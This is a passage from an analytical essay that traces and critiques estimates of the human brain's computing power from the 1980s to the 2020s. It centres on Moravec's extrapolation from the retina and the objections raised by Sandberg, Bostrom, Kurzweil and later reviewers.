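Merkle's other method estimated the brain's limit from its energy use. He calculated that a nerve impulse takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules for each millimeter it travels along an insulated fiber, because the fiber has to recharge its membrane. The brain runs on about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 of them for signaling, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimeter steps per second. He assumed that a signal passes about one synapse per millimeter, so the limit on synapse operations is the same.

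Both results are well above the 10^12 to 10^14 that Merkle got from the retina. He did not see a contradiction, because he considered an addition in a center-surround operation more powerful than a signal crossing one synapse, and so expected the brain to perform fewer additions than synapse crossings. The energy calculation is independent of both Binford and Moravec, but it only sets an upper limit, so it is compatible with a retina-based figure of either 10^13 or 10^15.

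The gap is easier to see in the retina itself. Suppose that a program simulates each of the 10^8 neurons by updating its voltage once a millisecond, and that each neuron has ten inputs. Multiplying every input by the strength of its connection and adding the results takes 20 operations. About five more allow for charge leaking out of the cell and for storing the new voltage. These are illustrative numbers for a very simple model:

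25 operations × 1,000 updates per second × 10^8 neurons = 2.5 × 10^12 operations per second

The simulation needs 2,500 times as much computation as the retina estimate. It updates its cells 100 times as often as Moravec's program processes an image, and it updates about 100 neurons per fiber. Together these make a factor of 10,000, but each update takes only a quarter as many instructions as a detection, which reduces the difference to 2,500. A biophysically detailed model would need far more computation because it divides each cell into many segments and calculates the flow of ions through each segment's membrane.

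*ripples and puddles* treats this as a choice of grain, the size of the piece of nervous tissue that a program imitates as a unit. Moravec set the grain at an edge detector, which has dozens or hundreds of neurons. He accepted that a finer grain would raise the computing requirement, "maybe a lot," because the program would have to reproduce every cell and could not use shortcuts that get the same result by other means. But the programmer would no longer have to find an efficient method for each function. With good models of neurons and a complete wiring diagram, imitating the brain would become a very large but straightforward simulation.

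A coarser grain should need even less computing, and Moravec allowed that some highly abstract program might run on the personal computers of the day. He thought that finding it could take geniuses lifetimes of work, or be beyond human ability. The edge detector was a practical compromise because engineers had already found the shortcuts at that scale. Carlsmith's review covers a later method, between the other two, in which researchers train a network to reproduce recordings from retinal cells. Carlsmith notes that some estimates based on such models are higher than Moravec's.

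## 1997 to 2000: scaling by volume raises the estimate to 10^14

In the late 1990s Moravec kept his retina estimate at 1,000 MIPS but took the human brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimeters, to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. He had used a ratio of 10,000 in *Mind Children*, so his whole-brain estimate rose tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He presented the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which he submitted to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in December 1997, and repeated it in his next book, *Robot*.

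### What vision programs could do at each speed

By then Moravec had more evidence from robot vision. The computers available to individual AI and robotics programs had at last passed 1 MIPS, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. His paper listed what vision programs could do as speeds rose.

| Computer speed | What a vision program could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Carefully hand-written programs |
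| 10 MIPS | Follow complex gray patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long drives by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including Moravec's own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations that ran far slower than real time |

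The entry for 1 MIPS fits the figure of 100 instructions per detection. At ten pictures a second, a 1-MIPS computer can spend 100,000 instructions on each picture, enough for 1,000 detections. That is plenty for following a line, because the program only has to look near where it last found the line. The retina makes a million detections per picture, so matching it takes a thousand times as much computing.

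The entry for 10,000 MIPS is an extrapolation from programs that took about an hour on 10-MIPS computers. Those programs ran 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer could run in just under four seconds. Moravec had no data for anything much harder, because research careers were too short and computer memories too small. His list therefore ends at 10^10 instructions per second, a ten-thousandth of the whole-brain estimate.

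The list also doesn't connect these tasks with amounts of brain tissue. Sphinx II, another program in the paper, was a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuitry and had a vocabulary of several thousand words. But nobody knew how much of the brain a person uses to do what Sphinx II did, so Moravec could not scale up from its 115 MIPS. For the retina, he knew both the task and the tissue that performs it, so he only had to decide how to measure the tissue.

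### From counting neurons to measuring volume

In his 2004 account, Moravec wrote that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He did not give this reason in the 1998 paper, where he wrote only that brain sizes imply an answer "if we can relate nerve volume to computation."

Scaling by volume assumes that a cubic millimeter of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimeter of retina. We can use Moravec's own neuron counts to work out how much computing this implies for each brain cell compared with each retinal cell.

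| | Retina | Brain | Brain divided by retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^8 | 10^11 | 1,000 |
| Instructions per second | 10^9 | 10^14 | 100,000 |
| Instructions per second per neuron | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tissue per neuron, in cubic micrometers | 150 | 15,000 | 100 |

Scaling by volume counts an average brain neuron as doing 100 times as much work as an average retinal neuron because it has 100 times as much tissue. If each neuron sat in its own cube of tissue, the cube would be about 25 micrometers wide in the brain and 5 micrometers wide in the retina.

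Larger neurons may well do more computation, since they have room for more synapses. Moravec put the brain's total at 100 trillion synapses, an average of 1,000 per neuron, so his estimate works out to one instruction per synapse per second. The same ratio would hold in the retina if its neurons averaged only ten synapses each. Anatomists could check this by counting, but Moravec cited no such count.

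The cerebellum, which helps control movement, shows why neuron count can mislead. According to Carlsmith's review for Coefficient Giving, it contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 percent of the brain's total, but only about 10 percent of its volume. Most of these neurons are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses. Scaling by neuron count would give the cerebellum 80 percent of the brain's computing power, while scaling by volume would give it 10 percent. If the total is 10^14 instructions per second, scaling by volume gives an average of about 150 per neuron in the cerebellum and about 5,000 per neuron elsewhere.

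The lower share seems more plausible. The cerebellum uses less than 10 percent of the brain's energy, and Carlsmith cites reports of people without a cerebellum whose intelligence is only mildly affected, though others have severe impairments. This is a reason to compare parts of the brain by volume rather than neuron count, but it doesn't show that the retina is a fair sample of the rest.

Scaling by volume has its own weakness, because much of the brain consists of long fibers that carry signals between regions, along with blood vessels and supporting cells. A program that imitates the brain may need very little computation for these parts. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's first reviewers, objected to scaling by volume. The new ratio was also ten times the highest Merkle had allowed when scaling by neuron count. Applied to his retina figure of 10^10, it would have given 10^15 for the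 whole brain.

### A thousand instructions per neuron

Moravec doubted that 1,000 instructions per second could simulate a neuron. He said a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. At that speed, a program would have only one instruction for each possible pulse, but it would need many more to add up the signals from 1,000 synapses each time.

The neuron models in Carlsmith's review mostly support this. The simplest needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron because it carries out one operation every 10 milliseconds. The Izhikevich model, a fairly simple model of neuron firing, needs 10,000 FLOP/s with steps of one millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane, needs a million FLOP/s with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Incoming signals add another 100 to 1,000 FLOP/s for a neuron with 1,000 synapses, at Carlsmith's firing rates and one operation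 per signal. Moravec's allowance is therefore about enough for the simplest model, but only a tenth of what the Izhikevich model needs and a thousandth of what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs.

The figure was for programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and Moravec noted that almost all nervous systems contain assemblies of that size. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, each assembly gets 1 MIPS, as much as the PDP-10 he had used at Stanford. The brain has room for 100 million such assemblies. If a program updated each one ten times a second, it could use 100,000 instructions for each update.

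Whether that is enough depends on what the assemblies do, and engineers do not know this for most of the brain. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program might then need to track only those variables, though working out how they change could still take a lot of computing.

Moravec also thought that much of the human brain consisted of repeated structures, because the genome is too small to specify its wiring. An insect's genome, by contrast, has a few hundred million bits for only about 100,000 neurons. He inferred that insects are largely hardwired, and that the human brain starts out regular and loses neurons as it learns. If so, programmers could reuse one program for many assemblies. That would save them a great deal of work, but the computer would still have to run every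 copy.

Moravec did not apply his reason for using volume consistently. In the same paper, he compared a 100-MIPS Navlab computer with a housefly that has 100,000 neurons, which again comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. But that figure is an average for the human brain, and insect neurons are generally much smaller. If the retina's small neurons are credited with less computing, a fly's should be too. At the retina's rate of ten instructions per second for each neuron, the fly would be equivalent to only 1 MIPS.

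### The retina's dimensions and the ratio of 100,000

Moravec's descriptions of the retina do not quite give a ratio of 100,000. In 1998 he wrote that it was less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A full square centimeter of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters, and the ratio is

1,500 / 0.05 = 30,000

He wrote "less than," so this is a minimum. Reaching 100,000 would require a square retina only about 5.5 millimeters wide.

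In December 2000, Moravec gave different dimensions. He now described the circuitry that detects edges and motion, without the light detectors, as a patch a tenth of a millimeter thick and two centimeters wide. A disc of that size has a volume of 0.031 cubic centimeters, which makes the ratio about 48,000. A square patch would have a volume of 0.04 cubic centimeters, for a ratio of 37,500.

Moravec also gave a figure by weight, 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue. At that rate, retinal circuitry worth 1,000 MIPS would weigh 0.02 grams. He put the brain at 1,500 grams and 1,500 cubic centimeters, or one gram per cubic centimeter, so the disc he described would weigh 0.031 grams.

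| Basis for the retina's size | Volume in cubic centimeters | Ratio | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998: 1 cm square, 0.5 mm thick | 0.05 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2000: square 2 cm wide, 0.1 mm thick | 0.04 | 37,500 | 3.8 × 10^13 |
| 2000: disc 2 cm wide, 0.1 mm thick | 0.031 | 48,000 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| 2000: 50,000 MIPS per gram | 0.02 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Size needed for the 1998 ratio | 0.015 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
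| 1998 thickness with 2000 width (disc) | 0.157 | 9,500 | 9.5 × 10^12 |

The ratios calculated from Moravec's stated dimensions and weight are all below 100,000, by factors of 1.3 to 3.3. He rounded up generously, though in 2000 he wrote "almost 100 million MIPS." His "few hundred" instructions per detection that year would imply 3,000 MIPS for the retina. Multiplying that by a ratio of 48,000 gives 1.4 × 10^14 instructions per second for the brain, which is close to his estimate because the higher instruction count nearly offsets the lower ratio.

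The last row of the table combines the retinal thickness Moravec gave in 1998 with the width he gave in 2000. This lowers the ratio to about 10,000 and returns the whole-brain estimate to its 1988 value. The tenfold increase therefore depends on either using a narrow retina or leaving out most of its thickness. Leaving out the photoreceptors is defensible, since a robot's camera does their job. But Moravec's count of 10^8 retinal neurons includes them, and without them each remaining neuron does the equivalent of more than ten instructions per second. Anatomists also measure a larger retina than he described in either year, which would lower the ratio further.

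### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec offered Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 as support for the estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second on special-purpose chips. According to Moravec, chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would need

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

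to keep up. This is where his rating of 3 million MIPS for the machine comes from, and it is one-thirtieth of the whole-brain estimate. Evolution did not prepare the brain for chess, so a person presumably uses it inefficiently when playing. In a chart caption for the book, Moravec called it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else," could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. A computer with a thirtieth of the brain's power would then play about as well as he did.

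The speed of Deep Blue is uncertain. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, gave a higher figure in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). He estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. At 200 million positions a second, that makes up to 8 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The system's theoretical peak of a billion positions a second would raise the figure to 4 × 10^13, or two-fifths of his estimate.

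Kasparov's efficiency is a much larger problem, because nobody has measured it. The check amounts to a division:

brain's computing power = Deep Blue's computing power / Kasparov's efficiency

An efficiency of 1/3 would give about 10^13, the 1988 estimate, and 1/3,000 would give about 10^16. Neither efficiency is obviously less plausible than 1/30. People can be very inefficient at unfamiliar tasks, and Moravec himself rated human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10^14 of the brain's supposed power. He seems to have got the 1/30 figure by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his estimate for the brain, and then judged the result reasonable.

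The check also assumes that Kasparov and Deep Blue needed similar amounts of computing to play equally well, though they played very differently. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, by Hsu's account, while a human player considers very few and relies on recognizing good ones. Kasparov might have needed less computing than Deep Blue, so the match does not give even a lower limit for the brain's computing power.

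Hsu's account of the matches shows how much the program mattered. In the 1996 match, Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. For the rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chips and made it adjustable between games. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software, but chose to work on its chess knowledge instead.

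Hsu also thought that a single redesigned chip, searching 30 million positions a second, might be enough to beat the champion from a desktop computer. At 16,000 instructions per position, it would rate about 480,000 MIPS, or 1/200 of the whole-brain estimate. If IBM had built it first and won, Moravec's argument would have implied that Kasparov used his brain with an efficiency of 1/200. The chess result is compatible with the estimate but gives it almost no independent support.

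### Memory as a check

Moravec's other check compares speed with memory. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS and its memory at 100 million megabytes, which gives one megabyte per MIPS. He had noticed that computers have about the same ratio. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million bytes of memory and did a million calculations a second, and supercomputers in 1990 had a billion of each. At this ratio, a computer takes about one second to run through its memory once.

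The memory figure does not use the retina, so this check is more independent than the one from chess. But both of its inputs are rough. Moravec introduced the byte per synapse with "lets say," and Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses goes up to 10^15. With that many synapses, the same rule would give a billion MIPS.

The rule itself also allows a wide range. Moravec's example is Apple's early Macintosh line, whose models all ran at about half a MIPS.

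| Model | Memory in megabytes | Seconds to run through memory | Implied speed of the brain, in instructions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh | 1/8 | 0.25 | 4 × 10^14 |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Mac Plus | 1 | 2 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Mac Classic | 4 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^13 |

The last column divides the brain's 10^14 bytes by each model's time. Apple sold all four computers, although Moravec called the last one "intolerably slow." The four values span nearly the whole range from the 1988 estimate to four times the 1998 one. He also listed machines well outside that range. Audio and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes per MIPS.

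It is not clear why a brain should follow the rule. Moravec wrote that computers keep to the ratio because customers want to spend their next dollar on whichever of speed or memory is holding them back, and because people use computers at human speed. He concluded that the ratio "seems to hold for nervous systems too." That conclusion depends on his estimate of 100 million MIPS, so it can't be used to support the estimate. An independent measurement of the ratio in some animal's nervous system would have provided a real test.

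### The effect on Moravec's forecast

In 2000 Moravec was more cautious about scaling from the retina. He called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges," and repeated those words in *Robots, After All* (2003). His caution applies to the multiplication by brain size, where he had no program to compare with the tissue.

Moravec could accept the risk partly because a large error would not change his forecast much. In *Mind Children* he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. After raising the requirement tenfold, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 by about 2030, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster. He thought computing power per dollar was doubling every year in the late 1990s. At that pace, an extra factor of ten would delay the forecast by a little over three years, and the factor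 of 3.3 between his 1998 dimensions and his ratio of 100,000 would delay it by less than two. If the doubling time went back to two years, as it had been before the 1980s, the delays would be twice as long.

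## 1998 to 2008: the first reviewers and Moravec's replies

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Moravec's 1998 paper with readers' comments and his replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that the paper did not anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter and said he was better at making up ideas than fighting for them. Hanson and Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, mainly doubted that hardware sets the pace of AI. The objections to the brain estimate itself came from Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Paul Hughes, another reader.

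### MIPS as a unit

Sandberg began with the unit, MIPS. A computer's MIPS rating depends on the benchmark program used to test it and on the design of its processor, since one design may need several simple instructions where another needs a single complicated one. He thought the ratings worked well enough for similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that they meant much for very different systems. He accepted them because there was nothing better and because such errors matter less in an estimate made in powers of ten.

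Moravec answered that he took his ratings from standard benchmark suites, which test memory as well as calculation, and that their results usually agreed to within a factor of two. This answer covers comparisons between computers, but nobody can run a benchmark on a retina. Moravec partly avoided this problem by rating a program that does the retina's job. His figure of 100 instructions still depends on what counts as an instruction.

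Ten years later Sandberg had data on the question. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a human brain into software, compared the MIPS and FLOP/s ratings of many computers. The two ratings tended to rise together, but the number of FLOP/s per MIPS varied by a factor of at least 100. For forecasting, they used a cautious rule that amounts to

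millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.8

At 100 million MIPS, this rule gives about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one-seventeenth of the 10^14 FLOP/s obtained by counting each instruction as one floating-point operation. The rule is based mostly on far slower computers, so it doesn't correct Moravec's figure, but it shows that converting his estimate to FLOP/s could add an error of a factor of ten or more.

### A flat, highly optimized tissue

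Sandberg was more worried that the retina might not represent the rest of the brain. He called it highly optimized and "fairly stereotypal" (its structure varies little), and thought this could introduce a significant bias. The retina also has to be flat to work, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, appears to be a dense three-dimensional network and might have significantly more computing power. Carlsmith later cited the difference between the retina and the rest of the brain as one reason he put less weight on functional estimates.

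Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical, and wrote that he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He explained that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough to see through. That would make the whole-brain estimate too high. But the estimate could also be too low, because evolution had more freedom in the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, and may have found better designs there.

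In this reply, Moravec admits an error of unknown size and direction. The reply does not justify 10^14 as a central figure, because he gave no reason to think that the two effects are equally large. The whole-brain estimate falls to 10^13 instructions per second if average brain tissue does a tenth as much computing per cubic millimeter as the retina, and rises to 10^15 if it does ten times as much. Someone who doesn't know the direction of an error can reasonably keep the middle value as a best guess but should put a wide range around it, whereas Moravec's paper gives a single number.

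### Neurons or volume

Sandberg considered the ratio of 100,000 a trivial error, since the paper gives the correct neuron counts a few paragraphs later. He argued that the brain and retina can't be compared by volume because their tissue is structured differently. He counted 10^11 to 10^12 neurons in the brain and 10^8 in the retina, so the ratio should be 1,000 to 10,000. From this he concluded that Moravec's estimate of 10^8 MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small."

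His own numbers give the opposite result:

1,000 MIPS × 1,000 = 10^6 MIPS

1,000 MIPS × 10,000 = 10^7 MIPS

If Sandberg's smaller ratio is right, the whole-brain estimate falls to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions per second, and Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg gave the right size for this correction but the wrong direction, perhaps because he was thinking of his next calculation, which does give a higher figure. Moravec did not mention the mistake in his reply.

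Moravec defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons need as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor neither. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computation as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Those 50 neurons would have only 2,500 synapses in total, so he was not assuming that computation is proportional to the number of synapses.

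This is a good reason not to treat every neuron as equal, but a weaker reason to treat every cubic millimeter as equal. Evolution could have optimized each tissue and still produced very different amounts of computing per cubic millimeter. Similarly, a truck engine and an aircraft engine may both be as good as their designers could make them, yet one may produce several times more power per kilogram. Moravec's own remarks about transparency give one reason to expect such a difference between the retina and the cortex.

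### Sandberg's count from cortical columns

Sandberg also offered an estimate that did not use the retina. He took the cortex to have 30 billion cells, organized into columns of about 100 neurons that each represent a single "state" or unit of thought. He put the number of columns at about 10^8 and assumed that each connects to 1 percent of the others:

10^8 columns × 10^8 columns × 0.01 = 10^14 links

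10^14 links × 100 spikes per second = 10^16 spike events per second

A spike is a brief pulse that a neuron sends. Sandberg thought it reasonable to assume that dedicated hardware could process each event with one instruction. Processing the cortex's events would then take 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is 100 times Moravec's estimate.

The result is proportional to the square of the number of columns, so rounding that number changes it a lot. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, which Sandberg rounded to 10^8. The unrounded number gives 9 × 10^14 links and 9 × 10^10 MIPS, nine times Sandberg's total. It also implies 30,000 links per neuron, far more than the average of 1,000 synapses that Moravec assumed. Sandberg's rounded number implies about 3,300, which is more plausible.

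The firing rate matters even more. Sandberg's 10^14 links match Moravec's figure for the number of brain synapses, so each link may be roughly one synapse. Carlsmith assumes that a synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signal per second, rather than Sandberg's 100. At those rates, the column count falls to 10^13 to 10^14 instructions per second, and the top of that range equals Moravec's estimate. Sandberg's rate makes more sense if every link carries the output of a whole column, since 100 neurons that each fire once a second produce 100 spikes a second. The column count therefore isn't strong evidence that Moravec's figure is too low.

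Moravec rejected the method of counting switches, which he had used himself in the 1970s to estimate the brain's power, but he didn't dispute any of these numbers. He argued that a system's structure can make a huge difference to how much useful computation it gets from its switching, and that only the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it." He was right if the goal is to replace the brain with an efficient program. But an engineer who doesn't know what a piece of cortex computes can't measure the final result, and can only count the switching or extrapolate from tissue like the retina.

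### Processes inside neurons

Hughes asked why Moravec treated a neuron as a simple on/off switch. He suggested that microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, might play a vital role in the brain's computing. If so, he wrote, Moravec would have to raise his estimates at least a hundredfold.

Duch saw no evidence for this. He pointed out that microtubules occur in the cells of all animals and plants, and asked why our minds should then depend so much on our brains. He added that the Hodgkin-Huxley model of ion flow already describes the behavior of isolated neurons very well.

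Moravec replied to Hughes that his comparison started with the whole retina as a working unit, not with neurons. Whatever happens inside the cells has already contributed to the detections that the retina delivers, so his reply did not depend on whether microtubules compute anything.

The retina estimate counts results instead of parts, so objections about hidden computation inside neurons don't affect it. The estimate would stay the same even if the microtubules in each retinal neuron performed a million hidden operations a second.

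By contrast, estimates that count the brain's parts can include activity that has no effect on what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who treated each unit of a microtubule as a bit that can switch within nanoseconds. He arrived at 10^28 FLOP/s for the brain, 100 trillion times Moravec's figure. The whole difference comes from this switching, which may be activity of that kind.

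Moravec said his answer holds "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects." This is a serious weakness, because his method covers every mechanism but leaves out any result that isn't on his list. If each fiber of the optic nerve also carried results that took another 900 instructions per image to compute, the retina estimate would rise to 10^10 and the whole-brain estimate to 10^15.

In his reply, Moravec wrote that the retina adapts to huge variations in light, a function his calculation leaves out. His 100 instructions cover only detecting an edge or a movement in a video picture, after the camera has already adjusted to the light.

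Moravec's answer also fails if a process does little in the retina and a great deal in the cortex, because even careful measurements of the retina's output could not reveal such a process. Sandberg had questioned exactly this assumption, that Moravec's "postage stamp" of retina was representative of other nervous tissue.

### Bostrom's lower bound

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's estimate as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he counted signals at synapses:

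10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure, but thought the true value might be much lower because the brain is highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so counting every neuron's signals overstates the useful computation.

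Bostrom also considered whether the retina was a fair sample of the brain. He thought it was, if anything, less redundant than the cortex. He reasoned that edge detection is simpler than higher thought, so evolution and individual learning have presumably optimized it more.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's use of the figure as a lower bound. If the cortex is more redundant than the retina, it does less useful computing for its size, and scaling up from the retina gives too high a number. The argument therefore supports the claim that 10^14 operations per second would be enough, but Bostrom concluded that human-level AI would probably need at least about 10^14, even with very advanced optimization. Sandberg had also called the retina highly optimized, but he thought the cortex's three-dimensional wiring might give it the advantage, and neither he nor Bostrom had measurements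 to settle the matter.

Bostrom also described the scaling step incorrectly. In his account, Moravec calculated the processing capacity of an average retinal neuron and multiplied it by the number of neurons in the brain. With Moravec's 1998 neuron counts, that method gives only 10^12 instructions per second, not the 10^14 Moravec had reached by using volume.

The difference would have changed Bostrom's forecast. He expected the best supercomputers to reach his lower bound, 10^14 operations per second, between 2004 and 2008. By his own figures, the fastest one in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If he had followed the method he described, supercomputers would already have passed his lower bound when he wrote.

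Bostrom's most useful observation was that Moravec's estimate might not apply to the first human-level AI. A computer with 10^14 operations per second would be enough only if programmers could replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something that needed much less computing. Bostrom pointed out that they might learn how to do this only after building a whole artificial brain. In that case, the first human-level AI would need more computing than Moravec's figure allows.

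In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate. He also mentioned, without naming it, work on reproducing the early stages of hearing that had led to the same figure of 10^14 for the whole brain.

### Kurzweil's comparison with hearing and the cerebellum

The same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described an estimate based on hearing in *The Singularity Is Near*. It came from Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote programs that reproduce parts of the human auditory system. Among other things, the programs had to locate a sound by measuring the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the brain regions responsible at 0.1 percent or more of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000 to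 get 10^14 for the whole brain.

Moravec had told Sandberg that he lacked this kind of evidence, a program matching another part of the brain. Bostrom may have had the same work in mind, in which case the two reports count as a single check. Kurzweil wrote "at least" 0.1 percent, so 10^14 is the highest total his numbers support. If the regions contain 1 percent of the brain's neurons, the total is 10^13.

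Kurzweil restated the retina argument with a weight ratio of 75,000, which gave about 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. He also cited a University of Texas simulation that needed 10^8 calculations per second to model a region of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons. Scaling up by neuron count gave 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

Kurzweil considered the three results comparable, but he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. The table scales all three by number of neurons, using 10^11 for the brain and Moravec's 10^8 for the retina.

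| Part of the brain | Neurons | Calculations per second | Per neuron | Whole brain, by neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^8 | 10^9 | 10 | 10^12 |
| Regions that locate sounds | 10^8 | 10^11 | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Region of the cerebellum | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10,000 | 10^15 |

Measured this way, the retina figure is 100 times lower than the hearing figure and 1,000 times lower than the cerebellum figure. Much of the agreement therefore came from using a different measure for the retina.

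Comparing the retina and the cerebellum by volume instead of neuron count narrows the gap between them, but a large one remains. On Carlsmith's figures, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. At 10,000 calculations per neuron, the whole cerebellum would need 6.9 × 10^14 calculations per second, and a brain with the same density throughout would need about 7 × 10^15. That is 70 times Moravec's estimate, compared with a gap of 1,000 by neuron count. If the 10,000 simulated neurons were typical of the cerebellum, this mildly supports his preference for volume. It also suggests that two parts of the brain can differ by a factor of 70 in computation per unit of volume, although some of that gap may come from how efficiently each program was written.

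Kurzweil chose a more conservative figure of 10^16 calculations per second, 100 times the retina figure, because work on how the brain functions was at an early stage. Like Moravec, he thought that errors of this size hardly affected his forecast. He estimated that computers a thousand times too slow would become fast enough in about eight years.

### The estimate in *Whole Brain Emulation*

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed estimates of the brain's computing power and classed Moravec's as an estimate by analogy, unlike the more common method of multiplying neurons by synapses and signals. They repeated none of Sandberg's objections from 1998. Their table gives the correct total of 10^8 MIPS but lists each neuron at 1,000 MIPS, a million times Moravec's figure of 1/1,000 of a MIPS.

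They sorted brain models into 11 levels of detail and put Moravec's estimate at level 3, where a program tracks the activity of populations of neurons instead of individual cells. This matches Moravec's description of programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. Their own level 3 calculation does not use the retina and closely resembles the column count that Sandberg had sent to Moravec ten years earlier.

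| | Sandberg, 1998 | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^8 columns | 10^8 populations |
| Connections between groups | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Events or updates per second | 100 | 100 |
| Operations for each | 1 | 1 |
| Total per second | 10^16 | 10^15 |

With a tenth as many connections, the total is ten times Moravec's estimate instead of 100 times. The calculation is separate from his, so the two figures give each other some support, but Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable."

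The choice of level makes a much larger difference. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a level 4 model, which simulates every neuron's spikes, needs 10^18 FLOP/s, and that a level 5 model, which also simulates the electrical behavior of each cell's parts, needs 10^22. They were interested in these levels because they wanted to know how to copy a particular person's brain. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. Moravec's programs would be simulations in this sense, and could replace the brain's methods with ones that need less computation.

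## 2010 to 2026: what else the retina computes and what it costs to model

Moravec conceded in 1998 that the retina estimate could be too low if the retina sends the brain information about more than edges and motion. Neuroscientists already knew of some other outputs, and they found more over the next decade. Gollisch and Meister (2010) reviewed them in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* to help explain why the vertebrate retina needs at least 50 types of cell. The two functions described in most textbooks, sharpening the image and adjusting to brightness, did not seem to require so many, because the horseshoe crab manages both within its layer of photoreceptors.

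### Results beyond edges and motion

Gollisch and Meister argued that many types of ganglion cell each detect a specific feature of the scene. The table lists the main examples and an animal in which researchers have found each one.

| Function | What the cells do | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Texture motion | Fire when a fine pattern moves, whatever its direction | Cat |
| Object motion | Fire when an object moves differently from its background | Mouse |
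| Approach | Fire when a dark object expands, but not when it moves sideways | Mouse |
| Anticipation | Fire at or ahead of a moving object's true position | Salamander |
| Omitted stimulus | Fire when one flash in a regular series fails to come | Salamander |
| Spike timing | Fire early if their patch of a new image is dark, late if it is bright | Salamander |
| Switching | Briefly signal brightening instead of dimming after a large image shift | Salamander |

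*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) describes a retinal function that depends on color, which Moravec's calculation ignored. The researchers searched a model of the mouse retina for the color movies that would excite its ganglion cells most.

Several of these functions are kinds of motion detection, which Moravec did count. But a program can't perform them just by subtracting one image from the next at a single point.

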